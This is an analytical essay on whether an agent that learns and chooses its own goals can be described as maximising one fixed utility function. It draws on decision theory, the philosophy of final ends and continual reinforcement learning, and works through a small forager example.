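# Whether learned goal selection can be represented as a fixed utility function

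## What does it mean to say that a self-chosen goal serves a fixed one?

According to the fixed-goal claim, if an agent chooses its own goals, all of them are sub-goals of a single goal that never changes. For example, when a student drops medicine for law, a friend might remark that she only ever wanted a secure and interesting life, and that medicine and law were two routes to it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics take something similar for granted. The philosopher Totschnig (2020) observes in *Fully Autonomous AI* that they generally call a machine autonomous when it can work without human guidance, and assume that it works towards a goal it did not choose and cannot alter.

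Learning makes the claim harder to assess. An agent that learns may change its goals as evidence comes in, and it may also change its goal-selection rule, the process that determines which goal it adopts next. Whether one fixed goal persists through these changes depends on what it means to have a goal, which people debate mostly in terms taken from decision theory.

### Agents, utilities and goals

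An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. A simple example is a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater. The agent's history is the full sequence of its observations and actions, such as "18 degrees, heater on, 21 degrees, heater off". Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history, such as "heater on whenever the last reading was below 20". A policy covers histories that never occur, so someone who watches the thermostat through one mild winter sees only a small part of its policy.

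A utility function gives each possible outcome or history a number, higher for what the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry with her hands free has utility 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and getting wet has 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

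EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, since she ends up dry and encumbered whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the order of the outcomes is the same. But taking the umbrella then has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order.

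An outcome can be a whole history rather than a single event. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines utility on histories of interaction between an agent and its environment. Such a utility function can rank entire lives, including those in which the agent changes its goals partway through.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues for the sake of another. If someone saves money in order to travel, and travels because she likes it, saving is an instrumental goal and travelling is a final one. "Sub-goal" in the fixed-goal claim means an instrumental goal. Writers on artificial intelligence often describe goals in terms of utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an expected utility maximiser's final goals to be whatever its utility function over outcomes describes, and Dennis (2020),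 in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, reports a popular framing in which maximising expected utility is the agent's goal. Describing goals this way is harmless for a machine whose program contains a utility function and uses it. For other agents, it conflates the numbers that an observer attaches to outcomes with an aim that the agent has.

### What a representation theorem proves

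The numbers usually come from a representation theorem, a proof that preferences of a certain shape match the ranking that some utility function would produce. The best known is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and imposed four axioms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, summarises them. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference under small changes of probability. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference between them as it was. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function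 u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: au + b, with a above zero, serves just as well as u.

We can derive the walker's utilities from her preferences, without finding the numbers in her head or assuming that she ever calculated anything. We offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble between her best outcome (free and dry) and her worst (wet), and vary the chance of the best. By continuity, there is some chance at which she is indifferent. If that chance is one half, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway up the scale, which is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it is one third, the utility is a third of the way up, which is 4 on a scale from 2 to 8, as in the other set of numbers. Independence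 then lets us replace "carrying the umbrella" with its equivalent gamble in any more complicated lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best.

So the theorem shows that she chooses *as if* she maximised expected utility, but it implies nothing about what goes on inside her. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, and it is still a machine. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to behave, stay the same. Holmes now places a high value on putting Irene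 Adler in danger but still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, and they no longer describe his state of mind. A critic might reply that no one's beliefs and utilities could change like this while their preferences stayed the same. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply relies on an extra assumption about how utilities and preferences are connected in a real mind, which the theorem does not contain.

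The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the missing premise the Reality Condition: if we can represent a person as having certain degrees of belief and utilities, then she really has them. One reason to doubt it is that the same person also fits other representations, including some in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she fails to maximise expected utility. Behaviour alone is also a poor guide because, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) explains, we can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we already know its beliefs, and its beliefs only if we already know its preferences. For example, a man may carry an umbrella because he is sure it will rain and minds rain a little, or because he thinks rain is unlikely but minds it a great deal.

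Defenders of the theorems can stipulate that having a utility function just means having the corresponding preferences. This makes the Reality Condition true by definition. But "she has a fixed utility function" then only restates her preferences and no longer explains them, and the defender still has to show why this restatement is more useful than the alternatives.

### Three readings of the fixed-goal claim

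With these distinctions in hand, the claim comes apart into three.

On the behavioural reading, the agent acts as if it maximised one fixed utility function. This is a claim about the agent's policy, and it can be tested by looking for a utility function that fits. How hard it is to find one depends on what the function may be defined over. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utility is defined over whole histories.

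On the mechanistic reading, something inside the agent represents a fixed goal and selects the other goals by it, so evidence for this reading has to concern how the agent works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes one such test that psychologists use on animals. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If a rat with only a little training stops running to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represented the water as a goal. If it keeps running there, it seems to act from habit. With machines, researchers can also look inside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a model directly for goal-relevant representations, partly because inferring a goal from behaviour requires the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything relevant and can design the test environments,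 and that the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new settings. Either method may find a goal without finding a fixed one. A rat that represents water as its goal today may pursue water, food and sleep without any lasting goal that they all serve, and the maze experiment wasn't designed to detect such a goal.

On the justificatory reading, a choice of goal can be rational only if a further, fixed goal supports it. On this view, the student who picks law needs a reason, and that reason must lie in something she already wants. Totschnig finds a version of this view in the writing on artificial intelligence, in the claim that a system without a well-defined goal would either do nothing or act arbitrarily, and so would not count as rational. The well-known argument that a rational agent never changes its final goal starts from the same idea. Neither observing behaviour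 nor inspecting the mechanism can confirm or refute this idea, because it concerns what would make a choice reasonable.

Each reading can be true of an agent even if another is not. A device that looks up its next move in a printed table may act exactly as a utility maximiser would without representing any goal. A chess program may contain an explicit, unchanging aim and still make random errors, so that its preferences between moves violate the axioms. If the justificatory reading is correct, a person with no fixed goal chooses her goals irrationally, but this does not imply that she has a fixed goal.

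Arguments for the fixed-goal claim often start from the behavioural reading and end with the mechanistic one. Totschnig mentions a woman who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for her family. Someone might treat her whole life as a single outcome and point out that some utility function ranks "politics first, family later, given what she learned in between" above the alternatives open to her. Her choices maximise that function both before and after the change. They might then conclude that she was after one thing all along, and that politics and family were her means to it.

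The argument is sound, or easily made so, up to its last sentence, and it establishes the behavioural reading for her case. The last sentence is about her motives, and to support it we would need either the Reality Condition or evidence from her own deliberation. Such evidence might show that she weighed politics and family against a common standard, or that she would have dropped the cause at any time on learning that it failed that standard. This evidence might well exist, but the utility function is not part of it, because we could have written down a function for her whatever her motives were.

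In a footnote to his article, Totschnig makes the fixed-goal claim about a model by Mark Witkowski and Kostas Stathis. Their 2004 paper on computational autonomy requires an autonomous agent to have "the ability to set and maintain its own agenda of goals". But Totschnig reports that their model gives the agent a preference ordering that ultimately determines which goals it adopts. He concludes that the agent's highest motivation is fixed and that the goals it sets itself are subordinate.

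This is better evidence than a representation theorem could provide. Witkowski and Stathis put the ordering into the model themselves, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour, and something fixed in the agent does select its goals. It is less clear whether the selected goals are therefore sub-goals. An ordering that ranks honesty above comfort determines which of the two an agent will pursue, but it does not make honesty a means to something else. Totschnig's conclusion follows if "subordinate" means only that a fixed standard controls which goals the agent adopts. If it means that the agent pursues those goals for the sake of a further one, the conclusion needs an argument that a standard for choosing between goals is itself a goal.

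### The forager

A small example shows the same difficulty. A forager has three days to gather food. Berries yield 0.5 units a day. With probability p, the apple trees bear fruit for all three days and yield 1 unit a day; otherwise they are bare throughout. Each morning the forager adopts the goal, apples or berries, with the higher expected yield for that day, and it updates its probabilities based on what it finds. It learns nothing about the apples from picking berries.

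Let p be 0.6. On the first morning the expected yield of apples is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, against 0.5 for berries, so the forager adopts apples as its goal. Only two histories can follow. If the forager finds apples, it becomes certain that the trees bear fruit and keeps the goal. If it finds none, the expected yield of apples drops to 0 and the forager adopts berries the next morning.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total yield |
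|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees bear fruit (probability 0.6) | apples, 1 | apples, 1 | apples, 1 | 3 |
| Trees are bare (probability 0.4) | apples, 0 | berries, 0.5 | berries, 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the trees are bare. On the second morning, did the forager's goal change, or only a sub-goal?

One natural answer is that the forager wanted food throughout and only learned where there was none. This fits its rule, which compares the options by yield and stayed the same. But "food" could mean the most food each day or the most food over the three days. With p at 0.6, both goals lead to the same choices, since starting with apples gives an expected total of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and no plan that starts with berries gives more than 1.9. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this difficulty for both behavioural and mechanistic approaches. It is hard to tell whether an agent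 has one goal or a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin.

The other natural answer is that the forager pursued apples on Monday and berries on Tuesday, and that yield mattered only in the process that replaced one goal with the other. Two foragers could have identical policies, and therefore the same table of histories, but differ on this point. One calculates and compares the expected yields every morning. The other follows a short list of instructions, "apples first; if you find any, apples again; if not, berries", and has no representation of food in general.

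## Does choosing a final goal require a further goal?

The justificatory reading, that only a further, fixed goal can make a choice of goal rational, rests on a regress argument, which leads from each standard of choice back to an earlier one:

1. A choice of goal that is not arbitrary needs a standard for judging the options.
2. That standard is itself a goal.
3. The chain of standards cannot go back for ever, so it ends in a goal that the agent did not choose.
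4. Therefore one fixed goal lies behind all the goals that the agent chooses.

Suppose the student drops medicine for law because she wants interesting work, and she wants interesting work because she wants a good life. If she can give no reason for wanting a good life, by this argument a good life was her goal throughout.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from instrumentalism. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines this as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends, or goals, cannot. If instrumentalism is true, people can choose a goal rationally only as a means to something else, so nobody can rationally choose a final goal.

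Totschnig reports a shorter version, which he finds in the work of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on artificial intelligence. A rational agent would change its final goal only if a higher-ranking goal warranted the change. By definition no goal ranks above the final one, so the agent never changes it. (A companion argument, that an agent harms its current goal by giving it up, does not depend on a ranking of goals.)

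### Are all standards goals?

A reasonable choice may not need a standard that singles out one option. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, imagines that Bob needs a car and no available car is clearly the best. At some point, staying undecided does him enough harm that he should just pick one. He then has a reason to buy a car but no decisive reason to buy the one he picks. Schmidtz thinks people often choose careers this way. A defender of the regress can accept this, because Bob's need for a car is still a background standard. But that need explains only why he chose a car at all. If the student's choice between law and teaching is like Bob's, no further goal determined that she would become a lawyer.

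The premise that every standard is a goal is weaker. A goal has a target, a state of affairs or activity that would count as achieving it, and many standards have none. The student may have a rule against taking any job that would require her to lie to her friends. The rule excludes some careers, but she doesn't take up any of the others in order to fulfil it. A standard can also be a disposition she has never put into words, such as a tendency to lose interest in work she can do without thinking. Emotions may play a similar part. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm gives them a central role in determining what we value, and uses this to explain how a person can be free to change what she cares about. If he is right, dismay at how a hospital treats a patient could lead the student to value something new without serving any goal she had before.

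A defender might use "goal" for anything that settles a choice, including rules, dispositions and emotions. It is then true by definition that choosing a goal requires a further goal. But this doesn't show that chosen goals are sub-goals, because a rule can settle a choice without being its purpose. Someone whose choice to become a lawyer was settled by a rule about lying to friends wouldn't become a lawyer for the sake of that rule. The argument works only if "goal" has a wider meaning in the premise than in the conclusion.

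Totschnig's reply to the shorter version also depends on this premise. He argues that a goal has authority only because of a value or principle that it should further. An agent that understands this may drop its goal if it finds that no value it recognises supports that goal. A value then warrants the change. It ranks above the goal, as the argument requires, but is not itself a goal.

The defender can still respond that a goal that furthers a value looks rather like a means to it. Totschnig also considers four accounts of where values come from: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution, or its subjective will. On any of them, he expects a machine with a general understanding of the world to change its original goal. The machine could then revise the goal its programmers gave it, but its highest value could still be fixed.

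### From some standard to one standard

Even if every standard is a goal and every chain of standards ends in one that the agent did not choose, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the student goes into medicine because she wants her parents' approval, as she has for as long as she can remember. On the wards she comes to care about patients who cannot argue for themselves. She decides that a lawyer could protect them better than a doctor, and switches to law. Her parents object, and she finds that she no longer minds.

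She had a standard for each choice, and each standard ultimately rests on something she never decided to want, but the two wants were different. She chose medicine because she wanted approval and law because she cared about the patients. By the end she no longer wants approval. That wish helped lead her to law, since without it she would never have seen the wards, but she isn't pursuing law to win approval.

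The mistake is a reversal of quantifiers, the logical terms "every" and "some". Compare:

For every choice there is some standard on which it rests (∀c ∃s).

There is some standard on which every choice rests (∃s ∀c).

The premises support the first statement, but the conclusion needs the second, which does not follow from it. Every child in a school has a mother, for example, but no woman is the mother of all of them. The inference has a long history. In *Intention*, Anscombe criticises an Aristotelian proof that uses it to argue that there is a final end for a person's actions, though she accepts that some chains of reasons must occur if anyone is to act intentionally.

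Frankfurt, in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, argues that a person cannot seriously consider what her final ends should be unless she already cares about some things. Someone who cared about nothing would have no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. For a similar reason, as *Harry Frankfurt, love and the good life* explains, he holds that nobody can answer the question of how to live without circularity. This is a good argument that a person must already care about something whenever she chooses her ends. It doesn't follow that she must care about the same thing every time, and Frankfurt himself says that these cares need not "be fixed unalterably". Schmidtz, who reports this concession, adds that people outgrow the concerns of childhood, and that over the years their choices shape the character from which they choose.

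In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams rejects the linear model of justification, in which each reason rests on a further reason. He writes that if we keep asking for the reason behind each reason, we must arrive at some practice of giving reasons that "holds itself up". Schmidtz takes this as a sign that even Williams, a critic of foundations, believes that justification has to rest on something unjustified, but Williams is describing where the linear model would lead. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair their ship at sea. They can question and replace any part while relying on the rest, but they can't replace everything at once.

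Williams also says that without the linear model, there might still be some reason for every practice, but there could no longer be one reason for everything. He doubts that we can find a reason for every practice in ethics, because some practices are so close to our experience that any reason we could offer for them would be weaker than the practices themselves. So Schmidtz is right that Williams expects some things to remain unjustified. But Williams also remarks that if we must end up with one unjustified practice, some people will wonder why we shouldn't end up with several.

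### Settling conflicts between goals

If the student has several standards, they can conflict. She may want both to protect her patients and to be home with her children in the evening. A defender can argue that she needs a further standard to weigh these, and that this further standard is the fixed goal. Garver, in a review of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, traces a demand of this kind to Henry Sidgwick, who claimed that rational choice requires a common measure for the options.

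Richardson (1994), whose book Garver is reviewing, replies that Sidgwick confused how general a judgement is with how much weight it has against other judgements. Some of our firmest judgements are concrete. The student may be more certain that she must not abandon a particular patient than of any theory of the good life. If so, she can use the concrete judgement to test the theory.

Richardson's alternative is to reason about ends by specifying them. In the chapter *Specifying ends*, he defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding a means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends we start with need not be strictly universal, in the sense of covering every possible act. "Protect patients", for example, leaves open which patients, by what work and how much the work may burden the student's family.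 She might specify it as "protect patients who cannot speak for themselves, through legal work that leaves my evenings free". This is a more exact version of what she wants, but it doesn't follow logically from the original end and isn't a means to it.

To avoid specifying arbitrarily, she needs a way to tell a good specification from a bad one. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes that she choose the one that makes all her ends fit together best, helped by a trained eye for her situation. He extends the method to ends that people value solely for their own sake. This answers the shorter regress argument for an agent with several final goals, because the agent can revise one in light of the others even though no goal ranks above them. An agent that values nothing besides a single final goal cannot do this, so the argument is stronger in that case.

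Some revisions specify an end by making it more exact. The vague original persists through these revisions, which might seem to support the fixed-goal claim. But in one of Garver's examples, a person sets out to become a doctor, learns more about the training and the work, and comes to prefer law school. This person has given up an end rather than specified it, because law is not a more exact version of medicine.

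The best fit among the student's ends is a lasting standard, but it does not seem to be her fixed goal. Its results depend on the ends she has, so someone with different ends would reach different results by the same test. And if she were aiming for a good fit, the easiest way to get it would be to stop caring about everything except one thing. She would reject that plan because she cares about her patients and her children.

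The good life, with which the regress began, is also a poor candidate. Garver cites Charles Taylor's view that a good life contains things like contemplation, a part in politics and a well-run household, in the right proportion. On this view, contemplation helps make the life good rather than getting its value from belonging to it. If Taylor is right, "she wanted a good life all along" means she wanted a life containing the things she valued, and she may have come to value them at different times.

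### Choosing surgery and pursuing it

Schmidtz accepts more of the regress than Richardson does. He agrees that a rational choice serves some further end, and argues that people can choose final ends in order to serve one. In his example, Kate is a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery and goes to medical school. She may want prestige, which would make surgery an instrumental end, but she may also come to pursue surgery for its own sake, as some people run for the sake of running. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

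Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it, so surgery can be a final end for her even if she took it up in order to have a career. If she practises medicine only for prestige and stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon. By contrast, once she settles on surgery, she has achieved the goal of settling on a career and no longer has it, but her reasons for treating patients remain.

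Schmidtz calls an end such as running two miles constitutive, because the run is itself a way of getting exercise for as long as it lasts. Surgery does not serve the goal of choosing a career in this way either. Kate has already chosen her career by the time she is at medical school, so her years there are not a way of choosing one.

Schmidtz thinks a person can choose a final end for one reason and pursue it for another. A critic might object that choosing something as a final end means regarding it as good in itself, so the two reasons must be the same. Schmidtz thinks this is a question about human psychology and that the evidence is against the critic. For example, someone may cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a job at a research university. It would be strange to infer that he can never write for any other reason, or that he will lose interest when he retires.

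Another critic might suspect that whatever drove Kate to look for a career still drives her in the operating theatre. Schmidtz grants that this is true of some people, who work only to keep busy or to make money. For others, he distinguishes valuing a thing from pursuing it. A man always values his car, but he has to pursue it only when the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can still value having a career when she is no longer trying to get one.

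Schmidtz's account is compatible with much of instrumentalism. As a teenager, Kate took a step that served a goal she had at the time, and surgery may have become a final end only later, as she grew into it. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves. This is still a problem for the fixed-goal claim, because Kate now has a final end that she doesn't pursue for the sake of the goal that led her to choose it.

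### Three models

Kate's wish for a career may itself serve a wider end. Schmidtz suggests that settling on a career, choosing a spouse and finding ways to help the community all belong to one overarching maieutic end, finding something to live for. He then gives three models, which differ in what they leave without a reason.

| Model | Reason for finding something to live for | End taken as given |
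|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Finding something to live for |
| 2 | It improves the chances of survival | Survival |
| 3 | It improves the chances of survival | None, since survival is now a means to the person's other ends |

The first two models suit a defender of the regress, since each ends in something unchosen. Schmidtz moves on to the third because the will to survive varies in strength, partly as a result of what people choose. Someone who finds nothing worth doing may lose that will. A person who wants to survive therefore has a reason to find things to live for. Once she has found them, she needs to survive to pursue them, and bare survival is no longer her goal. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

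The third model is circular, and one may doubt whether ends can support each other in this way. Schmidtz replies that each link is an empirical claim, such as that people with something to live for are more likely to survive, and that justifying every link justifies the chain. He admits that the argument has no starting point for someone with no wish to live, unless they have another desire that can serve as one, perhaps for happiness or to escape boredom.

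This reply doesn't show that the ends in the circle are good ones. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master whose devotion to the game has withered his capacity to find anything else important. The grand master's ends may support each other as well as Kate's do. Schmidtz criticises them by saying that the man may have less to live for than he could have had. Judging the whole set of ends by how much it gives a person to live for makes the overarching end look more like a permanent standard than the third model suggests.

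### Does "finding something to live for" ever drop out?

Schmidtz himself raises the best reply in defense of the fixed-goal claim. Kate stops trying to settle on a career once she has one, but she may continue to look for things to live for. This search has no natural end, because a person can always have more or less to live for. So perhaps finding things to live for was her one goal throughout, and surgery, her husband and everything else she took up were ways of pursuing it.

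Schmidtz first points out that the search can be satisfied. A person may have so much to live for that she should decline a new project, however worthwhile. He is right to put little weight on this. If she declines because another project would leave her with less to live for overall, she is still using the standard.

His other answer is that even if the search continues, a person can come to value the ends it leads to for their own sake. Suppose Kate's husband dies. If her devotion to him was only a means of having someone to live for, it should end once it no longer serves that purpose, and she should start looking for a replacement. Instead she goes on loving him, and no one else could take his place.

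Kate's grief alone doesn't show that her husband was more than a means to having something to live for. A defender could say that she acts from habit, like the well-trained rat in the maze. A better test is what she would do if, while her husband was alive, she met someone who would give her slightly more to live for. If her husband were only a means, she would have a reason to leave him, but a devoted wife would not see this as a reason to leave. The defender can answer that people have most to live for when they are not ready to make such exchanges. Schmidtz agrees, and thinks this is why Kate lets the commitment grow so deep. But then the search for something to live for gives her a reason to acquire ends that she will *not* pursue for its sake, so it can explain why she has those ends without making them sub-goals.

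It is also unclear how much the search directs her choices. Schmidtz says that we can compare possible ends by how much they would give us to live for. Elsewhere he says that the need to find such things pushes Kate to choose but doesn't guide her the way surgery does, and that at first it is too vague to rank her options. Both remarks can be true if the guidance comes mostly from what she has learned and become. Kate prefers medicine to jazz guitar because she is good at medicine and her friends find her playing intolerable. At fifty she might rank the same two careers differently, without having made a mistake at seventeen, because she would still want something to live for but different things would provide it.

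The phrase "finding something to live for" does have some content. Schmidtz uses it to explain why Bob should reject a life of drug-taking, which would leave him less able to pursue goals and less inclined to care about them. But if a defender counts every lasting attachment as finding something to live for, the claim makes no predictions. Schmidtz finds the same fault in psychological egoism, the thesis that all human behaviour is self-regarding, when egoists protect it by saying that people who help others do it for "psychic" rewards.

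So the reply partly succeeds. For someone like Kate, a single unchosen standard may figure in all her major choices of ends, but it doesn't make those ends sub-goals. The justificatory reading is also a claim about every rational choice of goal, so one such person isn't enough to support it. Schmidtz offers his models only as a way a human life could go. He says that people who are busy feeding their children don't need to look for anything else to live for, and that some people are gripped by an end they never chose.

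## Can any learning agent be described as maximising a fixed utility function?

Any learning agent can be described as maximising a fixed utility function if utility may depend on the agent's whole history. This is the weakest form of the behavioural reading, which requires only that the agent's policy maximise some utility function. The agent doesn't need to have reasons for its goals.

### The construction

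Take an agent with a deterministic policy π, which prescribes exactly one action after every history. Define a utility function on complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, given what came before it; U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π takes the prescribed action at every step, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better. A policy that departs from π with probability q has expected utility 1 − q, so it does worse.

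π scores higher under U than any policy that would lead the agent to act differently. Without this property the result would be trivial, because every policy maximises a function that gives every history the same number.

The forager, with p at 0.6, picks apples on the first day, continues if it finds any and otherwise changes to berries. There are eight ways to choose between apples (A) and berries (B) over three days, and the trees either bear fruit or don't:

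| Actions | Yield if trees bear fruit | U | Yield if trees are bare | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, A | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, B, A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, B, B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The forager's policy has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Picking apples every day has 0.6, because it matches the policy only when the trees bear fruit. Any plan that starts with berries has 0.

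U does not measure food, because it can rank a history with less food above one with more. When the trees are bare, gathering berries for three days yields 1.5 units, the most possible, but has utility 0, while the prescribed history yields 1 unit and has utility 1. But the forager's policy also maximises expected total yield, so its behaviour fits both U and total yield as utility functions.

The construction also represents differences in belief as differences in utility. A forager with p at 0.4 would expect more from berries and pick them every day, so its utility function would assign 1 to the last row of the table and 0 to the rest. We would naturally say that both foragers want food and disagree about the trees, but we can't establish this from behaviour alone, as with the man and his umbrella.

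Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a similar construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they propose training agents on a reward function learned from human feedback and want to show that a suitable function exists. They let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. They conclude that an optimal agent will certainly stay within H if H is not empty, but this conclusion needs a stronger condition. For example, if H contained only histories in which the forager finds apples every day, no policy could guarantee a history in H. The proof above avoids this problem because an agent can always do what its own policy prescribes, whatever it observes.

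### Why learning makes no difference

One might object that a learning agent has no single policy, since learning changes its policy. This is true if "policy" means the rule the agent is using at the moment, as it often does in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning, and contrasts such systems with the usual kind, which search for a policy and then stop learning once they are in use.

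Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two senses fit together. Their agent has a summary S(h) of its history and a set of working policies, each of which maps summaries to actions. A learning rule σ maps the history to a choice of working policy, possibly at random. The probability that the agent takes action a after history h is then

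λ(a | h) = Σ σ(ρ | h) · ρ(a | S(h)), summed over the working policies ρ.

The working policy ρ may change at every step, but λ does not. It specifies what the agent would do after every history, including every change that learning would make. This makes λ a policy in the wider sense, so the construction applies to it whenever it is deterministic.

The same holds for learning that changes more than the working policy. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) put everything about the agent into its state, including its weights, its memory and its update rules. An update function computes each new state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. By induction, the starting state and the history determine every later state, and therefore every later action. Abel and colleagues point out that this covers DQN and MuZero, two DeepMind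 programs that learned to play games.

Suppose a forager changes its goal-selection rule as well as its goal. After a day without apples, it stops comparing yields and adopts the rule "never go back to a food that has failed". It still picks berries on the second and third days, and its history determines its state, including which rule it is using. It has the same policy as the original forager, so the same U fits both.

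The reduction also works in the opposite direction. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove that we can describe any agent, in infinitely many ways, as switching between other agents according to its history. Even a thermostat that never learns switches between "heater always on" and "heater always off". They stress that the agent only acts *as if* it were searching among these alternatives. Both kinds of description fit every agent, so if describing an agent with one fixed utility function were enough to show that it has one fixed goal, describing it as switching would be enough to show that it keeps changing its goals.

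U, as defined so far, depends on what the forager picks but not on which goal it has adopted. To cover goals, we can count adopting a goal as an action. A history is then "adopt apples, pick apples, find none, adopt berries, pick berries", and U is 1 only if the policy prescribes the adoptions too. This distinguishes a forager that adopts goals from one that picks the same food without having any goals.

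Outside interference needs a similar step. Suppose that after a day without apples, an engineer resets the forager's p to 0.6 overnight. The next morning it tries apples again, but without the reset it would have picked berries. If the history leaves out the reset, the same history can lead to two actions, so the forager has no deterministic policy. If we count the reset as an observation, there are two histories, each with its own action.

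The proof works even if the engineer installs a completely different program, such as one for hunting. The policy then includes "after the installation, hunt", and U assigns 1 to a life that follows the policy. If we instead regard the hunter as a new agent, the proof applies to the forager and the hunter separately and gives each its own utility function, so no single function covers both.

### Agents that choose at random

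Many learning agents choose some of their actions at random in order to explore. For them the construction gives a weaker result. Let p be 0.5, so that apples and berries have the same expected yield for the day, and suppose the forager tosses a coin when there is a tie. If its history is worth u_A on average after apples and u_B after berries, then picking apples with probability q has expected utility

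q · u_A + (1 − q) · u_B.

This is a straight line in q. If u_A is larger, the best choice is q = 1, and if u_B is larger, it is q = 0. Tossing a fair coin is optimal only if the two are equal, in which case every value of q is optimal. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the general result that some deterministic policy is always optimal, because expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities.

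We can still let U(h) be 1 if the policy gives every action in h a positive probability. The forager that tosses a coin when there is a tie then maximises U, but so does one that always picks apples in a tie.

To get the stronger result, we have to write the random draw into the history. The forager observes heads or tails, and its policy is to pick apples after heads and berries after tails. This policy is deterministic, so the original proof applies. A program that takes its random numbers from an ordinary generator doesn't need this step, because the generator's starting number is part of the program's starting state. Oddly, the forager's utility function now gives 1 to "heads, apples" and 0 to "heads, berries", even though a forager that used the coin the other way round would pick each food just as often.

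### After a departure from the policy

Suppose the forager picks berries on the first morning by accident. It has learned nothing about the trees, so its rule is to pick apples on the second morning. But every history that starts with berries has utility 0, so apples and berries are equally good under U from then on.

For some agents, it isn't clear what the policy prescribes in such a case. The forager that follows a short list of instructions, for example, has none for the morning after a day of picking berries. To complete its policy, we need a convention, such as "pick berries". Any convention will work for the proof, because U doesn't depend on what happens after the first departure.

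If all histories have the same length, a utility function that adds 1 for each action conforming to the policy also supports the policy after the agent departs from it. A forager that breaks its rule on the first day can still gain 1 on each later day by returning to the rule. This function can fail if the agent's actions affect how long its history lasts.

For example, suppose the season lasts ten days and the forager's policy is to leave the valley for good on the morning after a day without food. The trees are bare, so on the first day the forager earns 1 for looking for apples but finds no food. If it leaves on the second morning, it earns another 1 and its history ends, for a total of 2. If it stays and picks berries instead, it earns nothing on the second day. But it then has food every day, so its policy no longer requires it to leave, and it earns 1 on each of the remaining eight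 days for picking berries as prescribed. Its total is then 9, so it earns more by breaking the policy on the second day than by following it.

Leike and colleagues' scheme prevents this because reward depends on the whole history so far. If H contains only histories that conform to the policy, the agent receives no more reward after one departure. But then, as with U, it gains nothing by returning to the policy.

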